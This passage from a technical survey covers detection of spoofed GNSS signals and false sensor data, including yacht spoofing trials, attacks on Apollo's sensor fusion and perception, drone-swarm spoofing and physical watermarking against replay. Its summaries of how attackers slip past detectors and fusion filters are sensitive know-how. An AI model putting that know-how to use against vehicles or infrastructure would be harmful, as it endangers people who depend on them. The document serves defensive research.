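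An attacker can't change the direction a signal arrives from by editing the signal. A convincing attack needs several transmitters in plausible places around the victim, which is expensive and awkward, especially if the victim is moving. Some newer methods try to identify the individual false signals. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) checks the directions and pseudoranges of pairs of signals against the satellites' published orbits, without needing the receiver's position. A single moving antenna can provide similar directional information. *Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) combines phase measurements with a low-grade motion sensor to detect spoofing and meaconing from one transmitter.

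### Why combinations work better, and the 2016 matrix

Power and distortion checks have opposite weaknesses, so an attacker who escapes one tends to trigger the other. Suppose the power check catches 95% of strong attacks and 10% of weak ones, while the distortion check catches 10% of strong attacks and 95% of weak ones. An attacker who faces only one check can choose the strength it usually misses and succeed 90% of the time. If the receiver runs both checks, attacks of either strength succeed at most 5% of the time.

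Against both checks, the attacker's best choice is a medium-strength attack, where neither check is at its best. Engineers therefore need to test the pair at medium strength. If each check catches 60% of these attacks and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the figure could be as low as 60%. False alarms also add up, so two checks that each raise one a week can together raise two. Lo (2020), in *Spoof Detection and Mitigation Technologies*, says that engineers can do much better by weighing the measurements jointly than by sounding an alarm whenever any one test fails.

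A drift check forces the attacker to move the false position slowly, which gives the distortion check more time to find the overlapping peaks. If the false position moves at half a metre per second and the attacker leaves the clock alone, the false pseudorange takes at least ten minutes to change by 300 metres, and the distortion check can search throughout that time. If the attacker could move the position at 50 metres per second, the distortion check might have only six seconds.

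Psiaki and Humphreys summarize their assessment in a matrix of 13 detection techniques and 13 attack techniques. For each of the 169 pairs, they rate the probability of detection as high, intermediate (or dependent on the case), or low. These ratings are expert judgments, not measurements. They also rank the techniques by cost, which they describe as subjective. The matrix gives no false-alarm rates, so a high rating doesn't establish that operators could live with the detector. Part of it looks like this:

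| Detection technique | Simulator not matched to the true signals | Simple meaconing | Matched to the true signals, one transmitter | Same, with nulling | Matched to the true signals, several transmitters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIM | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Power and sudden jumps | High | Intermediate | Low | Low | Low |
| Distortion | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate | Low | Intermediate |
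| Clock and position drift | High | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| The previous three combined | High | High | High | Intermediate | High |
| Several receiving antennas | High | High | High | High | Intermediate |

RAIM rates low against all 13 attacks. The combination of power, distortion and drift checks rates high against nine, although no single check in it rates high against any attack except the unmatched simulator. The other four attacks use nulling, which removes the interaction that the distortion check relies on. Psiaki and Humphreys think manufacturers might be able to add this combination through new firmware, though some receivers would need extra processing hardware.

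Detection with several antennas rates high against all eight attacks that use one transmitter and intermediate against all five that use more. This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows how the check works still needs the additional transmitters. Detection with a single moving antenna rates almost the same, but low against an attacker who can track the antenna's motion.

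Receivers still need these checks when signals are protected by cryptography. Signed navigation messages, and even the secret codes of military signals, rate low against meaconing because meaconing replays genuine signals. Combining several antennas with signed messages, power monitoring and drift monitoring rates high against all but one of the 13 attacks, meaconing with several receiving and several transmitting antennas.

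### The yacht tests

Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and Cornell University tried some of these ideas aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, at the captain's invitation. *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, by Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, describes the most dramatic attack, which took place during the second voyage, in 2014. False signals moved the yacht's apparent position from the Adriatic to the coast of Libya in 50 minutes. The attack was obvious without a detector, because the false course required a speed of more than 900 knots, when the yacht could manage about 15, and ran beneath Italy at depths of up to 23 kilometres.

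A year earlier, the crew on the bridge had failed to notice a gradual attack. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as it might in an ocean current. The crew steered to correct the drift, which took the yacht off course while the chart showed it on course. A backup GPS unit can protect against equipment faults, but it wouldn't have helped here because it would have received the same false signals.

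They later ran the logged data through a drift detector that compared GPS with dead reckoning, a prediction of the ship's position from its heading and speed. The yacht's speed sensor was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. They also assumed that the yacht had to stay within 200 metres of its planned course, as it might near a harbor. The detector missed the slow attack. At half a metre per second, the ship was 200 metres off course in about seven minutes, and a detector that tested the position every 250 seconds would run only once or twice in that time. When the false drift increased to two metres per second, the detector raised an alarm before the error reached 700 metres on four of the five test schedules.

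Over a short interval, the false drift is hard to distinguish from ordinary currents and wind, so testing more often wouldn't have solved this problem. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the best interval for different safety margins, allowing one false alarm a month. With a margin of three kilometres, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the worst attack they considered still had a 67% chance of pushing the ship past that margin undetected. The chance was over 90% for margins below 400 metres and close to zero for margins above seven kilometres. Drift monitoring with these instruments could therefore protect a ship in open water but not in a narrow channel. Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any detector using a modern ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably catch a subtle attack in time, and they recommended adding a receiver that can itself detect spoofing.

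The 2014 voyage tested such a receiver, with two antennas 14 centimetres apart. For each set of measurements, software calculated whether the phase differences between the antennas fitted signals from many directions better than signals from one direction. During the Libya run, the receiver alerted the crew before the false position was 50 metres from the true one. When Psiaki and colleagues reprocessed the data with five tests per second, the alarm came within about 0.4 seconds of the attack's start. The attackers waited about two minutes before moving the position, so a detector that took a minute would also have warned the crew in time.

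The detector did worse in other runs. When the false signals were not much stronger than the true ones, the two interfered and the measured phases fluctuated. In one run, the detector's score stayed near the alarm threshold for more than two minutes. It settled below the threshold, indicating spoofing, only after the false signals began to move away. That attack failed to deceive the ship's own receiver. In other runs, the detector lost track of the signals at the start and detected the attack only after finding them again. Psiaki and colleagues attributed many of these losses to poor tuning, and they got better results when they reprocessed the recordings with better tuning.

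Spoofing only some of the satellites caused a more basic problem, because the software assumed that the signals were either all false or all genuine. It eventually detected an attack that spoofed seven of nine satellites, but missed one that spoofed four of the nine and still gave the ship's receiver a false altitude. Psiaki and colleagues suggest that RAIM might catch such partial attacks, since the five genuine signals would contradict the four false ones. RAIM may therefore still be useful alongside a direction check, even though it fails against a complete, consistent set of false signals.

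### When the sensor's holder helps the attacker

The yacht's crew wanted to know where they were, but some people want their own receivers to report a false position. A fishing crew may want to hide that it has entered a closed area, and a person under house arrest may want to hide that they have left home. Psiaki and Humphreys call this the case of a cooperative victim, where the sensor's holder helps the attacker deceive the regulator, court or company that relies on the reports. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from ride-hailing, where a driver could falsify a phone's location to make a trip look longer and charge a higher fare.

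Some attacks become easier when the receiver's holder cooperates with the attacker. Canceling the true signals from a distance requires precise calibration, but a crew can shield the antenna from the sky. Faking several directions of arrival normally requires several transmitters around the victim, but someone with access to the equipment can feed each antenna separately. The matrix's ranking of attacks by cost therefore doesn't apply when the holder cooperates, and the high rating for several antennas holds only if nobody tampers with them.

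Human judgment no longer helps either, because the people on the bridge who would notice an impossible speed are now on the attacker's side, and a regulator ashore has only the track the boat reports. The crew can also choose a plausible track in advance, so a check for physically impossible movement may not detect the spoofing.

Psiaki and Humphreys recommend protecting the hardware with a tamper-resistant antenna and cable, and an opaque, tamper-resistant cover if the tracker has several antennas. The cover hides the antennas' arrangement and keeps anyone from attaching a transmitter to each one. Lo distinguishes false signals at a receiver's input from changes to the position it reports. The reported position also needs protection, because a holder who can alter it doesn't need to transmit anything, and even a perfect radio check at the antenna won't detect the change.

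### Receiver tests in 2025 and 2026

Two-antenna detection has since worked well on a larger set of live signals. In *Protection Levels Against Spoofing Using Dual Antennas*, Blanch, Lo and colleagues (2025) used recordings from Jammertest 2024, with antennas about 20 metres apart. Their method extends the residual check used in RAIM to both antennas together. False signals from one transmitter produce the same computed position for both antennas, which contradicts the known distance between them. The test flagged every large position error in the data, and its score stayed well below the alarm threshold when there was no interference.

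Blanch and colleagues designed the method with aviation in mind, since many aircraft already carry more than one GNSS antenna. Unlike their earlier version, the test doesn't require information about which way the platform is pointing. They also calculate a protection level, a bound on the position error that should hold with a specified, very high probability even under spoofing. However, the method assumes a single spoofing transmitter. The receiver may also track false signals for some satellites and genuine ones for others, as in the yacht test that fooled the earlier detector. The new calculation includes these mixtures, but Blanch and colleagues say they are still difficult to detect from the radio wave's phase without too many false alarms.

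Jammertest provides realistic signals but doesn't test detectors against an adaptive attacker. The 2025 event brought together 360 participants from 120 organizations, according to the European Space Agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*. Organizers broadcasting to so many groups at once can hardly tailor each attack to one group's detector.

Kriezis and colleagues also used the 2024 event to test their combination of power and signal-to-noise ratio on receivers that cost less than $400. A system of nine more elaborate stations at Madrid's airport cost on the order of millions of euros. The cheaper receivers need careful calibration, partly because their power readings change with temperature. The method also uses satellites that stay fixed in the sky. Their signals vary less than those of ordinary GPS satellites, so it can detect smaller changes. Kriezis and colleagues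 note that most spoofing in practice covers a wide area and has no particular target. A spoofer can't match the expected signal strength everywhere in such an area, which makes the spoofing easier to detect. The check would lose this advantage against someone targeting a single receiver.

Phones remain poorly protected against GNSS spoofing. Argo and colleagues report that Android has no built-in defense, although apps can read some of the measurements a defense would need. One research team tested three phones and found that they often tracked the false signals but left them out of the position calculation. When the team later tested 18 phones under a more demanding attack, many more reported the false position, which showed that the first test had made phones look more resistant than they were.

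Power checks are difficult to standardize across phones because a stronger input raises the gain reading on some models and lowers it on others. The European Commission's research center nevertheless evaluated an app based on these readings in *Field Detection of GNSS Interference Using Smartphones at Jammertest 2025*. Another approach checks whether signal strengths rise and fall together, which avoids relying on absolute values. Signals from one transmitter tend to fade together because they take the same path to the phone, while signals from real satellites take different paths. Argo and colleagues consider this approach more robust across phone models, but it has been tested less and may fail when the fake signals come from several transmitters.

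Phones that receive two frequency bands can compare them, but many use the first band to find signals in the second, so false signals in the first can disrupt both. Real spoofing events that deceived other devices did not deceive a chip that searched each band independently. An attacker who sends false signals in both bands could defeat this protection.

None of the phone methods that Argo and colleagues surveyed can restore a trustworthy position after detecting an attack. An app may recognize false signals but be unable to remove them from the phone's own location service, so the protection would have to come from the chip or the operating system. Argo and colleagues call for future tests to include adaptive attackers, cover many different phones, and report false alarms, detection delay and the remaining position error.

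## Comparing sensors of different kinds

Even when a vehicle's GNSS receiver detects nothing wrong with its signals, readings from the vehicle's other sensors may conflict with the position it reports. If false signals shift a car's computed position two metres to the left, its accelerometers, cameras and laser scanner still measure the real movement and the real road. An attacker who controls only the satellite signals can't remove that conflict. Deceiving the other sensors usually takes a different physical method for each, and all the false readings have to agree from moment to moment. The same reasoning applies in buildings, where researchers have compared Wi-Fi signals with video.

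Comparing sensors of different kinds is an old idea in satellite navigation. *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, by Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, lists six countermeasures from an early memorandum of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organization. One is a comparison with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

### How fusion weights sensors and rejects outliers

Self-driving cars mostly use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate so that each sensor can make up for the others' weaknesses. GPS works almost anywhere outdoors but loses accuracy when signals bounce off buildings. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, can locate a car to within centimetres by matching its scan to a stored map, but rain or an outdated map can spoil the match. Inertial sensors track the car's motion between these readings.

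Fusion usually relies on a Kalman filter, in which the gain determines how far each new reading moves the estimate. For a single coordinate,

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *K* is the gain, *P* is the variance of the current estimate and *R* is the variance of the new reading. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A LiDAR reading with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres gets a gain of 0.8, and a GPS reading with one of 20 centimetres gets 0.2. If the GPS reading is 30 centimetres to the left of the estimate, the estimate moves by only 6 centimetres, and the next LiDAR reading pulls it most of the way back.

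Before using a reading, the filter checks for outliers with the chi-squared test. It discards the reading, or limits its effect, if

(*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) > 3.841

where *z* is the reading and *x* is the estimate. Noise alone exceeds this threshold about 5% of the time. In the example, the filter would reject GPS readings more than 44 centimetres from the estimate.

Both rules depend on *P*. If the estimate's standard deviation rises to 50 centimetres, the gain for the same GPS reading rises to 0.86, and the filter accepts readings up to about a metre away. This is reasonable when noise is the only problem, because new data should change an uncertain estimate more. But it also means that fusion gives the least protection against an attacker when the estimate is uncertain. The filter also uses the uncertainty that comes with each reading, and a counterfeit GPS signal can appear as precise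 as a genuine one.

### Inertial sensors and slow drift

A GNSS spoofer's signals have no effect on an inertial sensor. But an inertial unit calculates position by adding up accelerations, so its errors add up too. A constant error *a* in acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. With an error of one millimetre per second squared, the position is wrong by 5 centimetres after ten seconds, 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten minutes.

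An inertial comparison, like a receiver's other drift checks, limits how fast a false position can move but not how far it can eventually go. Humphreys and colleagues estimated that a receiver with a stable clock and a low-drift inertial unit could withstand an attack for several hours, after which a patient attacker would gain control undetected.

Calibration weakens the check further. According to the trade magazine Inside GNSS, comparing inertial and satellite positions essentially requires using GNSS to recalibrate the inertial unit regularly. The check therefore depends on the signal it tests, and a slow false drift in that signal may be absorbed into the calibration as ordinary inertial error.

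Unpredictable motion makes the attacker's task much harder. GPS World explains that when a car hits a bump, its satellite antenna rises by a few centimetres and the inertial sensor records the acceleration. Counterfeit signals that don't include the bump won't match the inertial sensor's reading.

In *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (2017), Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues tested this effect against a worst-case attacker in a simulated Boeing 747 landing. Their monitor compares the satellite measurements with the inertial prediction and adds up the chi-squared scores over the approach. They had shown earlier that an attacker who knew the aircraft's exact path could slowly introduce a dangerous error without triggering an alarm. In real flight, gusts push the aircraft off any exact path and the autopilot responds. The autopilot also responds to the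 false position, which creates new motion that the inertial sensors measure.

The simulated attacker tracked the aircraft from the ground and calculated the most harmful false signals, allowing for tracking errors. The monitor still detected the attack easily unless the tracking was almost perfectly accurate and had no delay. This is a stronger result than the estimate of several hours suggests, but it depends on the aircraft moving in ways the attacker can't reproduce, so a stationary receiver wouldn't benefit. *Optimal INS Monitor for GNSS Spoofer Tracking Error Detection*, by Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan, describes a later monitor that looks specifically for the pattern tracking errors leave over time. Engineers can choose how long it accumulates data to achieve a required probability of missing an attack.

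Inertial checks protect road vehicles less when the false route is plausible. *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (2018) found that an attacker could, without raising an alarm, mislead road tracking that combined GPS with inertial sensors. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) still describes false routes that fit the vehicle's motion and the road network as a way to get past filters that combine sensor readings.

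Phones have cheap inertial sensors that drift quickly, and there is little evidence for using them to detect spoofing. Argo and colleagues describe one study that tested an inertial comparison on two phones, but no spoofer was present, so the test could reveal false alarms but not whether the method catches attacks. Phones can also compare their GNSS position with one estimated from nearby networks. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) found that gradual, coordinated spoofing made this comparison less effective, and proposed checking the individual distance measurements before combining them into a position.

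### When fusion rejects the correct sensor

Before 2020, many researchers expected sensor fusion to protect self-driving cars from GPS spoofing, since false GPS readings alone couldn't determine the fused position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this on software from Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system already used in robotaxis. The software combined GPS, LiDAR and inertial readings with a Kalman filter, checked for outliers with a chi-squared test, and had a reported accuracy of 5.4 centimetres.

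The first results favored fusion. The team searched for the largest sideways deviation that false GPS readings could cause at different points in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases, even the best attack moved the fused position by less than 50 centimetres. An attacker needed a deviation of more than 90 centimetres to send the car off the road, and 2.4 metres to send it into the opposite lane.

In a few cases, however, the deviation grew exponentially and passed two metres. Ordinary sensor noise and errors in matching the LiDAR scan had made the fused estimate uncertain, so the filter gave the false GPS readings more weight. Once those readings had moved the estimate far enough, the filter rejected the correct LiDAR readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. The attacker couldn't predict when it would become possible, but could wait for an opportunity.

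They tested an attack that did this on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a Korean dataset. With two minutes available and the best settings for each recording, it took the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the opposite lane at least 91.3% of the time. When they instead chose settings from four Korean recordings and tried them on the fifth, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

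In the recordings, the car's steering couldn't respond to the attack, so the team calculated how Apollo would have steered. Accounting for this changed the success rates by less than four percentage points. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. They didn't attack a real vehicle, and they assumed the attacker could track the target's position accurately. Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software they could obtain, so the results don't establish whether other companies' cars are vulnerable.

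Shen and colleagues proposed three defenses. Better spoofing detection at the receiver would help but remains incomplete. More accurate LiDAR positioning would make the vulnerable periods rarer, but they thought this would require a technical breakthrough. In the short term, they favored a separate check with a camera that detects lane markings. They also pointed out that detecting the attack doesn't restore the car's correct position. Without that position, the car may have to stop in the middle of a highway.

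In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shen, Luo and colleagues tested a system that compares two estimates of a car's distance from the lane center, one from the fused position and one from the camera. It accumulates the differences with CUSUM and, after an alarm, stops the car within its lane. On recorded drives, it detected all the attacks and raised no false alarms. A method designed for drones and small robots, which predicts motion from control commands, did little better than guessing on the same problem. Cars' movements are harder to model, and a deviation of less than half a meter can take a car out of its lane.

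The camera check needs visible lane markings, but attackers can rarely exploit this because they can't choose where the take-over becomes possible. Of 1,813 starting points in the recordings, only 15 led to a successful attack on a stretch without markings.

The team then assumed an attacker who knew the check's design and settings and could control the fused position exactly, capabilities they considered very unrealistic. This attacker could cause a deviation of 0.7 metres without an alarm, or as much as 1.29 metres by acting when the lane detector's error was unusually large. Shen and colleagues conclude that the check keeps the deviation below the 1.3 metres needed for an attack on local roads. But the 2020 paper treated just over 0.9 metres as enough to leave the road, and by that standard the largest undetected deviations would still be dangerous.

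The team also tested data from an attack on the lane detector. While the car is stopping, the system gives less weight to whichever source would move the car further sideways. The average maximum deviation was only 8 centimetres. Nobody tested a simultaneous attack on the fused position and the lane detector. The team argued that no such attack existed and that coordinating one would be difficult.

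A test with a vehicle-sized chassis in a parking lot supports the stopping method more than the camera, because the software got the lane position from a map and the chassis's true location, not from a camera. With the defense, the chassis's largest distance from the lane center averaged 36 centimetres at about 14 kilometres per hour. Without it, someone had to stop the chassis by remote control. The researchers inserted the false positions digitally.

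### One object that deceives camera and LiDAR

In the GPS attack, the LiDAR was right, but the filter rejected its reading. A different failure occurs when every sensor is wrong at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, studied whether one physical object could stop both a car's camera and its LiDAR from detecting an obstacle. A sticker can mislead a camera but barely affects LiDAR, because it changes an object's color and not its shape. Shape affects both sensors, so the team used a computer to design altered shapes for ordinary objects, including a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or broken.

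They assumed full knowledge of the target's detection software and tested the fusion methods in Apollo and in Autoware, an open-source driving system. They digitally inserted each of three object types into 100 recorded road scenes, and over 91% of the attacks succeeded. Objects designed for one fusion method also worked against others about 75% of the time, so an attacker might not need exact knowledge of the target.

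A 3D-printed object escaped detection in 107 of 108 frames from a real LiDAR mounted on a vehicle. In a miniature scene with both sensors, the attack's success rate was 85% to 90% at 20 positions. The team tested collisions only in a simulator, where a car running Apollo hit an altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all 100. Before the system combined their results, the camera and LiDAR software had each missed the altered cone in every frame, so giving more weight to either sensor wouldn't have helped.

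The defenses Cao and colleagues tried worked only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal objects harder to detect. Retraining the camera software on examples of altered objects reduced it to 69%, while a more elaborate form of retraining reduced it only to 95%. These tests didn't include an attacker who redesigned the object to overcome the defense, and the researchers note that such an attacker can defeat all the data-filtering methods they tested. They suggest adding radar or placing more cameras and LiDARs at different angles. This might make the attack harder, but an object's shape affects radar too.

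Research on attacks like this one is still limited. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, only a few of which examined fusion. It found little testing in real conditions and a lack of defenses that check whether different sensors agree. It also argues that fusion introduces a new dependency, because attackers can target the rules that resolve disagreements between sensors.

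### The number of sensors and their independence

Suppose each of three sensors fails on 1% of trips. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one trip in a million. If a shared cause disables all three on 0.1% of trips, they fail together on at least one trip in a thousand, and adding a fourth sensor exposed to the same cause doesn't help. An attacker makes joint failure more likely by looking for the shared cause.

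Drones in a swarm, for example, can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with their GPS positions. If an attacker spoofs one drone, its false position contradicts the measured distances. But if false signals move every drone's GPS position by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between the reported positions don't change. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, found in simulations that one such comparison flagged only one of 60 slow attacks, or 1.7%, which was below its false-alarm rate of 5%.

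A larger swarm makes the attack harder, because producing exactly the same shift for many drones is difficult and may require several transmitters, but it doesn't solve the problem. A position reference that doesn't depend on GPS, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks at known locations, does help. In the simulations, this check distinguished attacks from normal flights perfectly when the false position moved at 5 centimetres per second or faster, and less reliably at 2. The references must also be independent of one another. When 10% of them failed together, detection fell from 100% to 17%.

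Using the same data, the swarm recovered its true position with an error of about 0.3 metres when the attacker controlled a quarter of the references. The error rose to 2.3 metres when the attacker controlled half, because the other references were no longer a majority. Park and Yoo also tested attackers who knew the defense. Attackers who delayed most of the false movement took 5.7 times as long to detect. If a false movement started with the reference's own drift and followed the same pattern, the two could not be separated. These results all come from simulations, without real drones or radio signals.

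Wiring can also connect sensors that measure different things. At Natanz, operators' screens and automatic alarms used the same falsified values. In the tests on a Singapore water testbed, an attacker limited to the sensors on one controller could still hide most of the abnormal readings. A count of the sensors an attacker needs, such as the 95% figure for replay, does not account for these connections.

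Another dependency arises when one sensor takes priority over the rest. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains that an aircraft's flight management system typically uses GPS first and switches to inertial and ground-based radio navigation when GPS is unavailable. Spoofed GPS appears available, so the switch may not happen. In some aircraft, integrating GPS with the other navigation systems in this way can make them fail when GPS is spoofed.

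A defender with many data sources can also look for combinations that a detector fails to check. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when two thermometers disagree, and a program uses their average to judge whether a machine is overheating. If both readings fall by five degrees, the detector sees no disagreement but the program judges the machine to be cooler than it is. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, measure this weakness for any group of sources that an attacker might control:

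Γ = min ‖*J b*‖, subject to *u* · *b* = 1

Here *b* is a small change to the sources, *J* describes how the detector's residual responds to that change, and *u* describes how the program's output responds. The margin Γ is the smallest change in the residual that an attacker can cause while doing one unit of harm. An attacker who controls both thermometers can lower their average by one degree without changing the difference between them, so the margin is zero. An attacker who controls only one must lower its reading by two degrees to get the same average, which also changes the difference by two degrees, so the margin is two.

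The team applied the measure to 17 sensor channels from a laboratory hydraulic rig. Their detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. But they also examined groups of one to four channels with four diagnostic tasks, and in 64.7% of these combinations there was at least one small harmful change the detector could not detect. The margin also depended on the task, and for one pair of channels, temperature and vibration, it varied more than 400-fold between tasks.

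Ranking groups by their margin helped when the team could check only a few. In ten checks using this ranking, the team found a median of four groups where an attack could cause a falsely reassuring diagnosis without an alarm. It found none by checking in random order and two by ranking groups by closeness to the alarm threshold, but it also found four with a simpler ranking that ignored the detector. After 100 checks, it had found 15 groups using the margin and 13 using random order. The margin describes small changes around one operating state, and Chebolu and colleagues found that it predicted harm poorly across different states and attacks.

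It can also show where an independent check would help. In a separate dataset on crop yields, a detector with five sources had blind spots in six of the 31 possible groups of those sources. A direct check on the fertilizer figures reduced the number to two, and a second check on acreage removed those two.

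## Sending a secret test signal and looking for its effect

The checks described so far detect false data only when it contradicts a model of the plant, the expected shape of a radio signal or another sensor. A defender can also disturb the system on purpose and see whether the readings respond. Suppose an operator turns a tank's heater slightly up and down in a secret, random order. The real tank's temperature follows the changes after a short delay, but a recording from last week can't, because the attacker made it before the operator chose the order.

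Control engineers call this active detection. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues compare it to a nonce in cryptography, a random number that one computer sends to another and then checks for in the encrypted reply. An old reply can't contain the number because it was recorded before the number was chosen. In a plant, the nonce is a small random change to the commands, and the reply is the plant's physical response.

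### The physical watermark

The first scheme of this kind was Mo and Sinopoli's physical watermark. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, describe how it changes an ordinary control loop:

1. At each time step, the controller calculates its usual command, *g*ₖ.
2. It draws a random number *e*ₖ, the watermark, and sends the actuator *u*ₖ = *g*ₖ + *e*ₖ. The random numbers average zero, so they don't push the plant off target in the long run.
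3. The Kalman filter uses the full command *u*ₖ to predict the next reading, so the prediction includes the watermark's expected effect.

The watermark affects both live readings and the prediction, so its effect cancels out of the residual. During a replay, the readings contain the old watermark's effect, which doesn't cancel the new watermark's effect in the prediction, so the residual stays larger than normal until the replay ends. The average chi-squared score rises by an amount proportional to the watermark's variance.

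The defender can also look for the watermark directly. Suppose the defender adds +1 or −1 to the command at random, the live output carries half of this signal, and the output also contains noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise hides the signal in any single reading. But the defender can multiply each output *y*ₖ by the signal that produced it:

*e*ₖ*y*ₖ = *e*ₖ(0.5*e*ₖ + *n*ₖ) = 0.5 + *e*ₖ*n*ₖ

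The first term is always 0.5, because *e*ₖ² is 1. The second is noise with a random sign, which averages zero. After *N* samples, the average match is therefore 0.5 with a standard error of 2/√*N*, which is 0.2 after 100 samples and 0.1 after 400. A recording carries half of an older signal, which agrees with the new one only by chance, so its average match is about zero. If the defender raises an alarm when the average falls below 0.25, the error rates are as follows:

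| Samples | Standard error | False alarms on live data | Missed replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 11% | 11% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 900 | 0.07 | 0.009% | 0.01% |

If the system takes one sample per second and runs tests back to back, 400-sample tests would cause more than one false alarm a day. Tests of 900 samples would cause a false alarm only about every four months, but each would take 15 minutes. According to Langner, the high-speed phase of Stuxnet's attack on the centrifuges lasted at most 15 minutes.

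The chi-squared test would be slower here because a replay raises the variance of the residual only from 4 to 4.5. It would need roughly eight times as many samples to be as reliable as checking for the watermark directly. Weerakkody and colleagues mention that the direct check can also help distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault.

### What the watermark costs

A watermark makes control of the plant slightly worse than the best possible. Engineers measure this loss as a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. Liu and colleagues show that the added loss is proportional to the watermark's variance. In the example, a signal of ±2 would need a quarter as many samples as one of ±1 but would add four times as much loss. More generally, Sinopoli writes that for a fixed false-alarm rate, the defender can reach a desired probability of detection by accepting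 either a longer delay or worse control.

Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, calculated the watermark that gives the best detection for a given loss of control performance, and tested the method in simulations. In a plant with several actuators, engineers can always get this best detection by putting all the randomness into one fixed combination of commands. Later designs also let each random value depend partly on earlier ones, which gives engineers more freedom to reduce the loss. But they have to limit this dependence because it leaves less new randomness in each value.

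Watermarks can still degrade control considerably. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a plant with four water tanks and examined watermarks that raised the control cost by 10% to 100%. Their replay attack example uses a 30% increase and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the detector ran every second, that rate would produce more than 4,000 false alarms a day, so a working plant would need a longer test or a larger disturbance.

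The defender also needs an accurate model to know what response to expect. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the model while the plant runs and adjusts the watermark as it learns. In a simulation that limited the loss in control performance to 10%, the algorithm learned for about 10,000 steps before a replay attack, and the detector's score rose clearly during the attack. The method assumes that nobody attacks the plant during learning.

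### Attackers who imitate the response

*Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) raised the main objection to Mo and Sinopoli's scheme. It compared two attackers. The first could read and replace the sensor readings but did not try to learn how the plant worked. The second could also read the controller's commands, and used them to learn how the plant responded and to make the false readings show a suitable response.

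They ran 500 simulations on a simplified model of a chemical plant and measured the share of each attack during which the alarm was on. The median was above 0.9 for the first attacker and about 0.2 for the second. They don't give a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.2 is real detection. They concluded that the scheme catches attackers who only eavesdrop, but not those who learn the system's model.

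However, the second attacker had both a model of the plant and access to the commands. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) separates these two advantages. Its attacker controls every sensor and knows the plant's model, the control policy and the statistical distribution of the watermark, but not the watermark's random values. Without a watermark, this attacker wouldn't need a recording. The attacker could simulate a healthy plant with invented noise and report readings that the controller couldn't distinguish from real ones.

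With a watermark, the defender can run two tests on *r*, the part of each reported reading that the model and the usual command don't explain. In an honest report, *r* is the sum of the watermark's effect and the plant's own random noise. The tests are:

1. The variance of *r* must equal the variance of the watermark's effect plus that of the noise.
2. After the defender subtracts the known effect of the watermark, the remaining variance must equal that of the noise.

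A small example shows why these tests restrict what the attacker can report. Suppose the watermark's effect and the noise each have a variance of 1. The attacker's sensors measure only their sum, *s*, which has a variance of 2. To pass both tests, the attacker's reported signal, *r*, must have a variance of 2, and its product with the watermark's effect must average 1. The attacker can't separate the watermark's effect from the noise, and the best estimate of that effect is half of *s*, so the product of *r* and *s* must average 2. Two signals with a variance of 2 can have an average product of 2 only if they are identical, so the attacker has to report *s* itself.

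Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that any distortion that passes both tests has zero average power, meaning its squared size averages zero in the long run. This is a much stronger guarantee than process models or sensor comparisons can offer when every sensor gives false readings. But it doesn't rule out a short distortion, which also averages zero over an infinite time. Real tests have to decide sooner, using thresholds and accepting some false alarms. The proof also depends on honest actuators, a secure network and an accurate linear model of the plant.

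The dispute therefore depends less on whether the attacker knows the model than on whether the commands stay secret, as Mo and Sinopoli's scheme had assumed they would. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) had already extended the method to some attackers who know the model, provided at least one actuator receives commands they can't read.

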